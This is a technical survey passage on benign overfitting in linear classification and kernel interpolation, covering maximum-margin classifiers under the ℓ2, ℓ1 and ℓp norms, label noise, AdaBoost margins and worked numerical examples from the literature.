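The minimum-norm interpolator of the ±1 labels is Xᵀa with a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y. It equals the maximum-margin classifier exactly when no aᵢyᵢ is negative. If some aᵢyᵢ is negative, a shorter vector exists that gives point i a margin (label times output) above 1 and every other point a margin of at least 1. With a long tail of total variance s, aᵢ is again about 1/s times the residual that the signal block leaves at point i, so aᵢyᵢ is positive unless the signal block alone gives point i a margin above 1.

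In the example with s = 1,000, the signal weight is about 0.07, so nearly every point is a support vector. With the original s = 10, the signal weight is about 0.73. The signal alone then contributes more than 1 at about a sixth of the points, and the two solutions differ.

For isotropic Gaussian inputs and labels that do not depend on them, Muthukumar and colleagues proved that all points are support vectors with probability at least 1 − 2/n if d > 10n ln n + n − 1. For n = 100 this means more than 4,704 dimensions. For a general covariance with variances λⱼ, and for all possible labellings at once, their sufficient condition is

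∑λⱼ ≥ 72 (n√(ln n) · (∑λⱼ²)^(1/2) + n^(3/2) ln n · max λⱼ + 1).

This condition is far from necessary for every training point to be a support vector. With isotropic inputs and n = 100, it requires about 239 million dimensions. In a simulation with n = 529 and d = 12,167, every point was a support vector even though the condition did not hold. Later work by Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu showed that a weaker condition is enough.

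The coincidence also shows why classical margin bounds do not explain this kind of generalisation. The main term of a standard bound on the error is (4/n)‖ŵ‖₂√(∑ᵢ‖xᵢ‖₂²). For isotropic inputs, ‖ŵ‖₂ is about √(n/d) and the square root is about √(nd), so the term is about 4 for every large d, although an error probability cannot exceed 1. Muthukumar and colleagues compared isotropic inputs with inputs whose coordinates are all noisy copies of one hidden variable. The margin grew with d in both cases, but the test error rose for the isotropic inputs and fell for the others.

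### Both tasks, one task or neither

Muthukumar and colleagues located the boundary between the tasks with a covariance that has two levels of variance. Let d = n^β with β above 1. A group of n^θ coordinates, with θ below 1, holds a share n^(−α) of the total variance d, and every other coordinate has variance close to 1. The true weight lies on one coordinate of the high-variance group. As n grows, the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator behaves as follows:

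- for α < 1 − θ, both regression and classification succeed;
- for α between 1 − θ and 1 − θ + (β − 1)/2, the classification error goes to zero, but regression loses the whole signal;
- for larger α, regression loses the whole signal and the classifier does no better than guessing.

Once α exceeds 1 − θ, survival shrinks like n^(1−θ−α), and regression, which requires survival near 1, fails. Contamination is of order √(n/d) = n^(−(β−1)/2), since the weights that fit the noise are spread over d coordinates. Classification only requires survival to shrink more slowly than contamination, so it still works while α < 1 − θ + (β − 1)/2. Adding low-variance coordinates increases β and so widens the range in which only classification works. Flipping a fixed fraction of the labels (less than one half) does not move these boundaries.

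The table gives rough values for n = 10,000, d = 1,000,000 and 100 high-variance coordinates, with no flipped labels. With these settings, the boundaries are at α = 0.5 and α = 0.75.

| α | Variance of each high-variance coordinate | Signal variance lost in regression | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 631 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 40 | 51% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 95% | 44% |

The changes are gradual at this sample size, and the theorem describes only the limit. Isotropic inputs correspond to α = β − θ, which always lies in the range where both tasks fail. When d is much larger than n, the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier therefore cannot identify one relevant coordinate among many with the same variance.

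These results for the minimum-norm interpolator also hold for the maximum-margin classifier when all training points are support vectors. Muthukumar and colleagues guarantee this for β > 2 and α > 3/2 − θ. For example, with d = n³ and √n high-variance coordinates, the maximum-margin classifier provably succeeds for α between 1 and 1.5, a range in which regression fails.

### Two clusters with flipped labels

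Most of the theory on flipped labels uses a different data model. A clean label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yμ + z, where μ is a fixed vector and z is noise with mean zero, so the inputs form two clusters centred at μ and −μ. Each training label differs from the clean one with probability ν.

Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, assumed that z is a rotation of independent coordinates with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and total variance of order d. An adversary may choose which labels to corrupt, up to a small constant fraction ν. Suppose that, for a large constant C and an allowed failure probability δ,

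- d ≥ C‖μ‖²n and d ≥ Cn² log(n/δ);
- ‖μ‖² ≥ C log(n/δ) and n ≥ C log(1/δ).

Then with probability at least 1 − δ the data are separable, and the maximum-margin classifier has test error at most ν + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d) for a constant c. The error therefore approaches the noise level if ‖μ‖ grows faster than d^(1/4).

Chatterji and Long's proof follows gradient descent on the logistic loss towards the maximum margin, and does not use the coincidence with the minimum-norm interpolator. A mislabelled point could have such a large loss that it dominates the updates. They show that in high dimension the exponential losses of any two training points stay within a constant factor of each other, so no single point dominates. The irrelevant coordinates make this possible, because the classifier can fit each mislabelled point using that point's own noise vector.

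Suppose that only k coordinates differ between the clusters, each by a fixed amount, so that ‖μ‖² is proportional to k. With k = n^1.5 and d = n^2.75, the conditions hold for large n, and the second term of the bound is exp(−cn^0.25). In a simulation with 100 points, 100 weakly relevant coordinates and 5% flipped labels, the test error fell as d grew beyond n, then rose again as irrelevant coordinates swamped the relevant ones. A result by Jin implies that no method can learn from a fixed number of clean samples when k is at most of order √d. Chatterji and Long's bound guarantees success when k grows like any power of d above 1/2.

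Later papers sharpened the bound for clean labels. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, gave a tight bound for clusters with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and Ke Wang and Christos Thrampoulidis studied Gaussian clusters. According to the survey of results in Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, both papers cover isotropic noise with ‖μ‖² up to about d²/(n² log n) when the labels are clean. When some labels are flipped, Wang and Thrampoulidis cover only isotropic noise with ‖μ‖² well below d/n, and Cao, Gu and Belkin have no result.

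### Why stronger separation stops helping

A calculation with idealised noise shows what flipped labels change. Suppose that the noise vectors zᵢ have squared length d and are exactly orthogonal to one another and to μ. Let t = ⟨w, μ⟩. The cluster direction contributes t to the training output yᵢ⟨xᵢ, w⟩ of a correctly labelled point and −t to that of a mislabelled one. Each point's own noise vector must supply the rest, which is 1 − t or 1 + t. The squared length of the weights is therefore

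t²/‖μ‖² + (n/d) · [(1 − ν)(1 − t)² + ν(1 + t)²],

and the smallest value occurs at t = (1 − 2ν) · n‖μ‖²/(n‖μ‖² + d). Since t is below 1, every point needs a positive contribution from its noise vector, and all points are support vectors.

On a new input from a cluster, the output has mean t towards the correct side and standard deviation ‖w‖. The ratio ‖w‖/t corresponds to contamination divided by survival. Its square is

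1/‖μ‖² + d/(n‖μ‖⁴) + [4ν(1 − ν)/(1 − 2ν)²] · (n/d) · (1 + d/(n‖μ‖²))².

With clean labels, the last term is zero and the ratio keeps falling as the clusters move apart. The main term changes from d/(n‖μ‖⁴) to 1/‖μ‖² when ‖μ‖² passes d/n. With flipped labels, the ratio stops falling at order √(νn/d). However far apart the clusters are, the classifier has to use each mislabelled point's own noise vector to put that point on the side of the boundary that matches its flipped label. It also needs a small correction for each correctly labelled point, because t settles at 1 − 2ν.

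The table gives the squared ratio for n = 100 and d = 10,000. The last column is for ridge regression on the labels with a very large penalty.

| ‖μ‖² | Clean labels | 10% flipped | 10% flipped, very large ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.78 | 1.66 |
| 30 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0058 | 0.0001 |

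For Gaussian noise and ‖μ‖² = 30, the probability of misclassifying a new point relative to its clean label is 0.4% with clean labels and 2.3% with flipped ones. From ‖μ‖² = 100 onwards, it is below one in a million in every column, so the plateau is practically invisible. The plateau matters when the noise has heavy tails, because the error then falls much more slowly as the ratio shrinks.

Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the plateau is real and does not depend on exact orthogonality. Their noise is z = gWξ, where ξ has independent coordinates with slightly more than two finite moments, W is a fixed matrix with WWᵀ = Σ, and g is a random positive scale that lets some inputs be much longer than others. If the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, the test error is at most

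ν + c‖Σ‖/(1 − 2ν)² · [νn/T + 1/‖μ‖² + T/(n‖μ‖⁴)],

where ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction and T is the total variance divided by the average of 1/g². For isotropic noise with constant g, T is just d and the bracket matches the calculation above up to constants.

How large d must be depends on the tails. If the noise is isotropic, the scale g is bounded, and each coordinate has four finite moments, d of order n³ is enough. With only three finite moments, d of order about n^3.67 is enough. Both results also require ‖μ‖ to grow faster than (d/n)^(1/4). This threshold is sharp when ξ is Gaussian, all variances lie between two positive constants, and d grows sufficiently faster than n². In that case, the excess error does not vanish if ‖μ‖ is at most of order (d/n)^(1/4).

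The threshold is lower than Chatterji and Long's by a factor of n^(1/4), and the rate also improves. For noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, Hashimoto and colleagues' estimate of the ratio replaces ‖μ‖⁴/d in the exponent with n‖μ‖⁴/d whenever ‖μ‖² is below d/n. In the example with k = n^1.5 and d = n^2.75, the bound improves from exp(−cn^0.25) to exp(−cn^1.25).

When labels are flipped, the proof by Hashimoto and colleagues again relies on the maximum-margin classifier coinciding with the minimum-norm interpolator. Earlier proofs also needed the noise vectors to have nearly equal lengths. Hashimoto and colleagues noticed that rescaling each noise vector to length 1 does not change the relevant quantities, so they need conditions only on the angles between the vectors. When the labels are clean and the clusters are much farther apart than the noise vectors are long, the two solutions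 can differ, so they use a geometric argument instead.

### Ridge penalties, heavier tails and an intercept

In the idealised calculation, a ridge penalty τ changes the factor n/d in front of the last bracket to nd/(d + τ)² and the d inside that bracket to d + τ. The first two terms of the squared ratio stay the same, so a penalty does not change the direction of the classifier when the labels are clean, but it removes the plateau when some labels are flipped. In the limit of a very large penalty, the weights point along the average of yᵢxᵢ, and the classifier no longer fits the flipped labels once n‖μ‖²(1 − 2ν) exceeds d. Tsigler, Chamon, Frei and Bartlett analyse ridge regression for classification in general.

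Okudo and Kobayashi (2024), in *Benign Overfitting under Learning Rate Conditions for α Sub-exponential Inputs*, extended Chatterji and Long's theorem to independent coordinates whose tails fall like exp(−t^b), with 0 < b ≤ 2, where b = 2 is the Gaussian case. The condition on the dimension becomes d ≥ C max(‖μ‖²n, n²(log(n/δ))^(2/b)), and the error bound becomes ν + exp(−c(‖μ‖⁴/d)^(b/2)). If the ratio ‖μ‖⁴/d is 100, the exponential term is exp(−100c) for Gaussian tails and exp(−10c) for exponential ones, although c also depends on b. The separation ‖μ‖ must still grow faster than d^(1/4). As motivation, Okudo and Kobayashi measured features inside convolutional networks trained on image data and found that many had heavier tails than a Gaussian. Hashimoto and colleagues allow much heavier tails, but their general bound falls only like a power of the ratio.

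All these classifiers have a boundary through the origin. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, added an intercept by appending a coordinate that always equals 1. This adds 1 to the inner product of every pair of inputs, so the noise vectors are slightly less orthogonal than before. To compensate, Kondo's proof requires the total variance of the noise to be at least of order n^(3/2 + 2/k + 1/ℓ), where 1/g has k finite moments and g has ℓ. If g is bounded and 1/g has four finite moments, this is n². With flipped labels, the requirement grows by a factor of 1/ν. The error bound keeps its form.

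For isotropic noise the extra condition is weaker than the other conditions, so the intercept adds no restriction. For other covariances it can be the strictest condition. It also depends on the units of the inputs, since shrinking all inputs tenfold divides their total variance by 100 but leaves the constant coordinate at 1. Kondo points out that the condition is only sufficient and may come from the proof technique.

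### The error at a fixed ratio of d to n

Benign overfitting requires d to grow faster than n, but exact formulas are known when d/n stays fixed. Andrea Montanari and colleagues derived the limiting error of the maximum-ℓ2-margin classifier for Gaussian inputs and labels from a logistic model. Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis independently obtained related results, including some for a mixture of two Gaussian clusters. Both groups used the convex Gaussian minimax theorem.

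For two isotropic Gaussian clusters with clean labels, the calculation is short. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the weights and μ. By the minimax theorem, some weight vector with cosine c reaches a margin h if

E[max(0, h − c‖μ‖ + g)²] ≤ (1 − c²) · d/n,

where g is standard Gaussian. The left side measures how far the points would fall short of the margin without help from the noise coordinates, and the right side how much help those coordinates can give. The maximum-margin classifier has the c that allows the largest h. Its test error is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds c‖μ‖.

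For ‖μ‖ = 2 the best possible error is 2.3%. The data become separable once d/n exceeds about 0.05.

| d/n | Cosine c | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.51 | 16% |
| 50 | 0.27 | 30% |

The error only rises with d here, because each added coordinate contains only noise. At d/n = 50, the formula from the idealised calculation also gives an error of about 29%, which suggests that near-orthogonality is already a good approximation.

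### Labels that no linear model generates

*The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) studies both regression and classification without assuming that the labels follow a linear model. A fixed number of coordinates, the block S, may have any distribution and any relation to the label. The remaining coordinates, the block N, form vectors that are nearly orthogonal for different training points. In Shamir's Gaussian example, this requires n³ log d to be much smaller than d.

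In regression, the weights on S leave a residual rᵢ at each training point, and that point's own vector in N has to fit it. The squared length of the weights needed for this is ∑ rᵢ²/‖xᵢ_N‖². The minimum-norm interpolator therefore chooses its weights on S by weighted least squares, with a larger weight on points whose part in N is short. It converges to the minimiser of

E[(y − ⟨x_S, v⟩)²/‖x_N‖²]

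over weight vectors v, whereas the best linear predictor on S minimises the unweighted average. If the true relation is linear, both have the same minimiser and the weighting does no harm. Otherwise the two minimisers generally differ, which explains the inconsistency mentioned earlier.

In Shamir's example, S is a single coordinate x₁, uniform between −a and a, and the label is e^(x₁) without noise. The squared length of the part in N is also close to e^(x₁), so the weighting cancels the label and the fitted weight on x₁ tends to zero. For a = 1, the best weight is about 1.10, with a mean squared error of 1.41, while the interpolator's error tends to 1.81 however many training points there are. The failure requires both a nonlinear relation and a length that varies with x₁. If all inputs had equally long parts in N, uncorrelated with S, the weighting would be constant, and the interpolator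 would find the best linear predictor even for nonlinear labels.

Shamir adds a more general obstacle. An interpolator that minimises the squared loss on the training data also minimises the absolute loss and every other loss that is zero only at an exact fit. For a target of 1 plus skewed noise, the best constant prediction is 1 plus the mean of the noise under the squared loss, but 1 plus its median under the absolute loss. Since both problems have the same interpolator, overfitting cannot be benign in both. A similar argument applies when a nonlinear function, such as a neuron's activation, transforms the output.

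Classification differs in one respect. A point whose output from S already exceeds 1 on the correct side needs nothing from N, and only a shortfall costs anything. The maximum-margin classifier's weights on S therefore approach the minimiser of

E[max(0, 1 − y⟨x_S, v⟩)²/‖x_N‖²].

This is a weighted squared hinge loss, although the training procedure does not use it. The formula also holds when some points are not support vectors, as in the example with s = 10, where a sixth of the points are not. When every point is a support vector, it reduces to the weighted least squares of regression.

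The question of benign overfitting then becomes whether minimising this loss also gives the right signs. The weighting matters less than in regression, because many different vectors v classify every point correctly. Shamir proved two positive results for clean data that some linear classifier on S separates with a positive margin, with labels flipped at rate ν and ‖x_N‖ between two positive constants:

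- if x_S is bounded, overfitting is benign for every ν below some positive threshold that depends on the distribution;
- if, given the clean label, x_S varies independently along one direction and symmetrically around it in the others, overfitting is benign for every ν below 1/2.

The second condition holds for two symmetric clusters that are centred on a common line through the origin and have a gap between them. The clusters can have different shapes.

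The noise threshold in the first result can be below 10%. Let S have two coordinates and let yx_S, for the clean label y, take the values (1, 0), (0.05, −0.05) and (0.05, 0.25) with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The first coordinate alone classifies every point correctly. If all inputs have equally long parts in N and noise flips 10% of the labels, the squared hinge loss is smallest at v ≈ (0.90, 1.68). The output for the middle value is 0.05 · (0.90 − 1.68) ≈ −0.04, so the classifier gets the clean label wrong on half of all inputs. The second weight is large because it increases the output at the third value, which reduces the loss more than the small negative outputs at the middle value increase it. When labels are flipped rarely enough, the loss from any wrong sign outweighs this gain, and by the first result all signs are correct.

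## Maximum-margin classifiers in the ℓ1 and ℓp norms

On isotropic inputs, the maximum-ℓ2-margin classifier cannot pick out one relevant coordinate among many, but the maximum-ℓ1-margin classifier can, because the ℓ1 norm favours sparse weights. AdaBoost approaches the maximum-ℓ1-margin classifier when its steps are small enough, so the theory of this classifier began as an attempt to explain boosting.

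### Boosting and the margin explanation

In the 1990s, experimenters noticed that AdaBoost's test error often kept falling long after its training error had reached zero. Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Lee attributed this to the margins of the training points, measured relative to the ℓ1 norm of the weights. For any threshold θ, their bound on the test error is the fraction of training points with a margin below θ, plus a term of order C/(θ√n), where C measures the complexity of the simple rules. Further rounds raise the margins and so lower the bound. Breiman disputed this explanation using simulations, and proposed a bound based on the smallest margin in the training set, the quantity that the maximum-ℓ1-margin classifier maximises.

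Liang and Sur (2020), in *A Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotic Theory for Boosting and Minimum-ℓ1-Norm Interpolated Classifiers*, related the margin to the test error when d/n approaches a constant. Their inputs are Gaussian with independent coordinates, the labels are random with probabilities that depend on ⟨x, w*⟩, and the true weight vector w* is spread over many coordinates. They proved that √d times the largest ℓ1 margin converges to a constant M. The test error also converges, to a limit that depends on the ratio of survival to contamination, as in the ℓ2 case. Both limits come from a system of three equations in three unknowns. In this model M determines the test error, but through equations that also contain d/n, the signal strength and the distribution of the signal's weights.

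The older bound is uninformative in an example with logistic labels, a signal of length 1 and 400 points, because its main term, 1/(√n · margin), exceeds 0.5 even without the logarithmic factors. The data become separable once d/n exceeds about 0.43, and above that ratio the simulated margins and errors agree closely with the formulas.

Liang and Sur also bound the number of rounds that AdaBoost needs to come within a fraction ε of the largest margin. With suitably small steps, the bound is about 12(d/n)/M² · n log²n/ε². In their example it falls as d/n grows, so adding features speeds up training. They bound the number of features in use when the training error first reaches zero by about 12d log²d/M². This exceeds d when d is large, so it does not show that the classifier is sparse. However, the argument for basis pursuit applies unchanged, so some maximum-ℓ1-margin classifier has at most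 n non-zero weights.

### Sparse ground truths and a few wrong labels

Overfitting cannot be benign at a fixed ratio of d to n. Chinot, Kuchelmeister and colleagues (2022), in *AdaBoost and robust one-bit compressed sensing*, let d be much larger than n and assume that w* has length 1 and an ℓ1 norm of at most √s, which holds for every s-sparse vector of that length. An adversary who sees all the data flips m of the n labels. For isotropic Gaussian inputs, the probability that the classifier disagrees with the clean label on a new input is at most of order

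((s + m) log^c d / n)^(1/3)

for some constant c. AdaBoost satisfies the same bound after a number of rounds that grows at most about linearly with n, because half the largest margin is enough for the proof.

With s = 5 and 100,000 points, the bound is about 0.04 for clean labels, ignoring logarithms and constants. If the adversary flips 1% of the labels, the bound is about 0.2, and adding data at the same flip rate does not reduce it. The bound therefore proves consistency only if the share of flipped labels goes to zero.

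The result also holds for non-Gaussian inputs, as long as the coordinates are independent and symmetric with moderate tails and no projection of the input falls too close to zero too often. For uniform and Laplace inputs, the proof gives an exponent of only 2/25 instead of 1/3. But in the simulations of Chinot and colleagues, the maximum-margin classifier had nearly the same error on Gaussian, Student-t, uniform and Laplace inputs, which suggests that the smaller exponent comes from the proof. The theorem does not cover random-sign inputs, because they violate the condition on projections.

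### A constant fraction of random flips

Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang (2024), in *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ1-margin classifiers*, showed that the error does vanish if the flips are random and not chosen by an adversary. Their inputs are isotropic Gaussian vectors, and the probability of a flip may depend only on ⟨x, w*⟩. This includes flipping each label with a fixed probability below 1/2, logistic labels, and Gaussian noise added before taking the sign. For large n, d between a constant times n and e to the power of a constant times n^(1/5), and a ground truth with at most about n/log⁴(d/n) non-zero weights, they prove that with high probability

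| classification error − √(c_σ/log(d/n)) | ≤ C/log(d/n)^(3/4),

where c_σ depends only on the noise. Here and below, the classification error is the probability of disagreeing with the clean label. This was the first proof that the maximum-ℓ1-margin classifier can overfit benignly, but the rate is very slow. To halve the error, one must raise d/n to the fourth power.

The logarithm has the same origin as in basis pursuit. Let u be the weight along w*, and let F(u) be the average of max(0, 1 − yu⟨x, w*⟩)² over the noisy labels y. This is the squared hinge loss that also appeared in Shamir's analysis. The Gaussian minimax theorem replaces the margin constraints by approximately

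⟨H, w⟩² ≥ n(F(u) + P‖w_⊥‖²),

where H is a Gaussian vector, w_⊥ is the part of the weights orthogonal to w*, and P is the fraction of points that the signal alone leaves short of the margin. In regression the right side was n(σ² + ‖w‖²), so F(u)/P now plays the role of the noise variance. With flipped labels F(u) cannot go to zero. If noise flips 10% of the labels, its smallest value is about 0.57, at u ≈ 0.78. The classifier must fit this remainder with at most n weights, and the squared length of those weights falls only like 1/log(d/n).

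For n = 10,000, d = 100,000,000, one non-zero true weight and 10% of labels flipped, this calculation gives a classification error of about 12%. For the ℓ1 norm, the complexity C is about √(2 log d) and the largest margin is about 0.05, so the margin bound is above 1 even without its constant factors and cannot explain this error.

### Why clean labels do not help much

For clean labels, Chinot and colleagues had left open whether the classifier does better when w* is exactly sparse, and their simulations hinted that it might. Stojanovic and colleagues proved that the possible gain is only logarithmic. For w* of length 1 with at most about n^(2/3)/log^(14/3) d non-zero weights, the error is of order

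(‖w*‖₁²/n)^(1/3),

apart from logarithmic factors, and this is both an upper and a lower bound. Other methods that do not maximise the margin reach order s log(d)/n on such data.

The theorem requires d to exceed a multiple of n^(2/3) and to be at most exp(c·n^(1/12)) for a constant c. If all constants equal 1, both conditions can hold only for n above roughly 10¹⁷. The mechanism does not seem to depend on n being this large, though.

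Stojanovic and colleagues attribute the slow rate to the points near the decision boundary. The ground truth classifies every point correctly, but its margin is tiny because the nearest of n Gaussian points lies only about 1.25/n from the boundary. A classifier can get a much larger margin by putting small weights on irrelevant coordinates to fit those points better.

The cost follows from the condition above. With clean labels, F(u) is about 0.27/u for large u, because only the points within a distance 1/u of the boundary fall short. Lifting them to the margin takes an ℓ1 norm of about √(0.27n/u)/t, where t² is roughly 2 log(ud/n). The total norm is therefore about

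u‖w*‖₁ + √(0.27n/u)/t.

A larger u increases the first term but leaves fewer points to lift. At the minimum, the second term is twice the first, so two thirds of the ℓ1 norm is on irrelevant coordinates. The calculation depends on the ground truth only through its ℓ1 norm, so a sparse vector has no advantage over a dense one with the same norm.

For the example with 10,000 points and one non-zero true weight, u is about 3.3, and about 2,400 points lie close enough to the boundary to need lifting. The largest margin is about 0.1, roughly 800 times the margin of the ground truth, and the classification error is about 2%. The rate s log(d)/n gives an error of about 0.2%, ignoring constants.

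Clean labels allow exact recovery in regression because real-valued labels fix the output at every training point. In classification, a sign gives only an inequality, so maximizing the margin can reduce accuracy. Stojanovic and colleagues suggest stopping coordinate descent early or training with a polynomial-tailed loss as possible remedies, but they have not analysed either. Their bounds hold for every classifier with a margin close enough to the maximum, so stopping slightly early would not change the rate.

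### Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2

Donhauser and colleagues proved a classification counterpart of their regression theorem for 1 < p < 2. The conditions on the inputs, the ground truth, p and d are the same. The labels contain a constant level of random noise of the kind just described. The theorem bounds the squared direction error, which is the squared distance between ŵ/‖ŵ‖₂ and w*. Up to constants, it is at most the largest of three terms:

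- q^(3p/2) d^(3p−3) (log d)^(3/2) / n^(3p/2), for the signal;
- n e^(Cq)/(qd), for the noise absorbed;
- (log d)^C/n, for a constant C.

Up to logarithmic factors, the first term is the regression signal term raised to the power 3/2, so it shrinks faster. At p = 1.1 and d = n², the exponents of n in the three terms are −1.05, −1 and −1. The squared direction error falls like n^(−1) up to logarithmic factors, while the excess risk of the minimum-ℓ1.1-norm regression fit falls like n^(−0.7). For d = n², the n^(−1) rate holds for every fixed p between 1 and 10/9.

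These rates are for the squared direction error, not the classification error. The probability of a wrong sign is the angle between ŵ and w* divided by π, which for small angles is about 1/π times the square root of the squared direction error. The table converts the rates to classification errors, ignoring constants and, in the last three rows, logarithms.

| Case | Squared direction error | Classification error |
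|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, random flips | 1/log(d/n) | 1/√log(d/n) |
| ℓ1, clean labels, fixed sparse w* | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1/3) |
| ℓ1.1, random flips, d = n² | n^(−1) | n^(−1/2) |
| Minimax rate, random flips | n^(−1) | n^(−1/2) |

The ℓ1.1 classifier trained on noisy labels has a faster rate than the ℓ1 classifier trained on clean ones.

The next table gives rough values for n = 10,000, d = 100,000,000, one non-zero true weight and 10% of labels flipped. For p above 1, the values come from choosing u to minimise uᵖ + (nF(u)/κ²)^(p/2), where κ is the expected dual norm of the irrelevant coordinates. The last column repeats the regression results for the same n and d with σ² = 1.

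| p | Classification error | Squared direction error | Excess risk in regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 3% | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 1.2 | 1% | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| 1.3 | 3% | 0.007 | 0.54 |
| 1.4 | 21% | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.00 |

Of these norms, ℓ1.2 works best here for classification and ℓ1.1 for regression. At p = 1.3, the signal weight is only about a fifth of its best value. This makes the regression fit very poor but has little effect on the sign of the output, because the noise-fitting weights contribute even less to the output than the signal does.

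The calculation also suggests that the first term in the theorem's bound is too large. Shrinking the signal weight by a constant factor increases the direction error by only a constant factor, so at d = n² the squared error should fall like n/d for every fixed p between 1 and 4/3. Donhauser and colleagues do not prove a lower bound that matches their first term.

They prove that when the noise level is constant, no interpolating classifier can do better than order n/d, whichever norm selects it. This is because the output of the irrelevant coordinates must outweigh that of the signal at each flipped point. The vector of these outputs over the training set therefore has length at least of order u√n, where u is the signal weight. Irrelevant weights of length η produce training outputs of length at most about η(√n + √d), so η²/u² is at least of order n/d. In the example with 10% flips, this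 means a classification error of at least about 0.1%, about a tenth of the best value in the table.

### Simulations and leukaemia data

Donhauser and colleagues repeated their regression simulation for classification, again with n = 100 and d = 5,000. They flipped 0%, 10% or 20% of the training labels and averaged the classification error over 50 data sets for each p. The best p was 1 with clean labels and strictly between 1 and 2 with flipped labels. As in regression, the effect appears at ordinary sample sizes, though only for the kind of signal that most favours norms near ℓ1.

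Their second test used a leukaemia data set with 72 samples and 7,070 features. They trained on 65 samples, tested on the other 7, and repeated this for 100 random splits. As in the simulation, p = 1 gave the lowest error without added label noise, and the best p was between 1 and 2 when they randomly flipped 5% or 10% of the labels. This is weaker evidence than the simulation because one mistake changes the error of a split by 14 percentage points, and all 100 splits reuse the same 72 samples. But the data are real, so nobody chose the ground truth to suit the theory.

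### Learners that treat all directions alike

The ℓ2 norm fails in the table because the maximum-ℓ2-margin classifier is rotation invariant, meaning that rotating all the inputs rotates the classifier by the same amount and leaves its predictions unchanged. On isotropic Gaussian inputs, a rotation-invariant learner cannot benefit from the fact that w* lies along a coordinate axis, whether or not it maximizes a margin.

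*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that rotation-invariant algorithms keep this handicap even with more points than dimensions. The labels follow a logistic model with an s-sparse w* of length 1, and the error measure is the excess logistic loss. Every rotation-invariant algorithm has an excess loss of at least order (d − 1)/n. Writing each weight as wⱼ = uⱼvⱼ and running gradient descent on u and v achieves order s log(d)/n. With s = 5, d = 1,000 and n = 100,000, these rates are about 0.01 and 0.0003, ignoring constants.

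The proof of the lower bound averages the problem over all rotations of w*. A rotation-invariant algorithm has the same expected loss on every rotated problem, so it cannot beat the best predictor for the averaged problem, which has to treat all directions as equally likely. The gap depends on the labels being random, because a learner that saw the true label probabilities could recover w* exactly once n exceeds d.

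This result mostly concerns models that do not interpolate. In Liang and Sur's example, which uses the same logistic model with a signal of length 1, the data are separable until n exceeds about 2.3d. Ghosh and colleagues' statement that the data are almost never separable when n > d is therefore too broad.

### Norms above ℓ2

None of these theorems gives the test error of a maximum-ℓp-margin classifier for p above 2. Chinot and colleagues and Stojanovic and colleagues treat p = 1, Donhauser and colleagues treat p between 1 and 2, and Liang and Sur give exact formulas for p from 1 to 2. Liang and Sur also construct a variant of AdaBoost that approaches the maximum ℓp margin for any finite p of at least 1, but for p above 2 they say only that an error formula "may be feasible" under a stronger assumption. Barzilai and Shamir cover every p above 1, including the ℓ∞ norm, but only for regression.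 The case p = ∞ matters for classification because full-batch Adam, without its stability constant, approaches the maximum ℓ∞ margin.

A rough calculation for Gaussian inputs estimates the classification error for ℓ∞. As in regression, nearly all the noise-fitting weights share one absolute value c, which a signal weight can reach without adding to the norm. If c is small, a single signal weight therefore also equals c. If the signal coordinate has variance 1, its output on a new input has standard deviation c. The noise-fitting block adds random output with standard deviation c√s, where s now denotes the total variance of that block, so the classification error is arctan(√s)/π.

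In the running example with a million small coordinates, s = 10 and the error is about 40%. If each small coordinate had variance 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁵, s would be 0.01 and the error about 3%. The minimum-ℓ∞-norm regression fit would still lose about 70% of the signal's variance on the same data when σ² = 1. In this calculation, classification requires only a small total variance in the noise-fitting block, a weaker condition than the one for regression.

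The ℓ∞ norm has a further weakness when several coordinates matter to different degrees, because they all receive the same absolute weight if c is small enough. For two signal coordinates with true weights in the ratio 10 to 1, equal weights cause an error of about 22%, even if the noise-fitting block adds nothing.

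## Kernel regression without regularisation

A kernel method computes a long, fixed list of features from each input, such as products of coordinates or waves of different frequencies, and fits a linear model to them. Without a penalty, this fit is the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator in feature space, so much of the ℓ2 theory applies. The overfitting can be benign when the input dimension grows with the sample size, but in fixed dimension it is not benign for any standard kernel that researchers have analysed.

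### A linear model on fixed features

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that equals the inner product of the feature vectors of x and x′. Most kernels in use have infinitely many features, but the minimum-norm fit can be computed from the inner products alone. Its prediction at x is k(x)ᵀKₙ⁻¹y, where Kₙ is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs and k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and the training inputs.

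The cosine features of the earlier experiment, cos(jz)/j for z between 0 and π, are an example. With all j from 1 to infinity, their inner product is

K(z, z′) = π²/6 − (π/2) max(z, z′) + (z² + z′²)/4.

The squared length of a weight vector is 2/π times the integral of f′(z)², where f is the function it produces. The minimum-norm fit is therefore the function through the training points with the least total squared slope. It joins neighbouring points with nearly straight lines, whose slight bend disappears as n grows.

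At a fraction t of the way between two training points, the noise contributes (1 − t)ξ₁ + tξ₂ to this fit, with mean square σ²[(1 − t)² + t²]. Averaging over t gives an excess risk of 2σ²/3 from the noise. More data bring the points closer together but do not change this average, so the overfitting is tempered.

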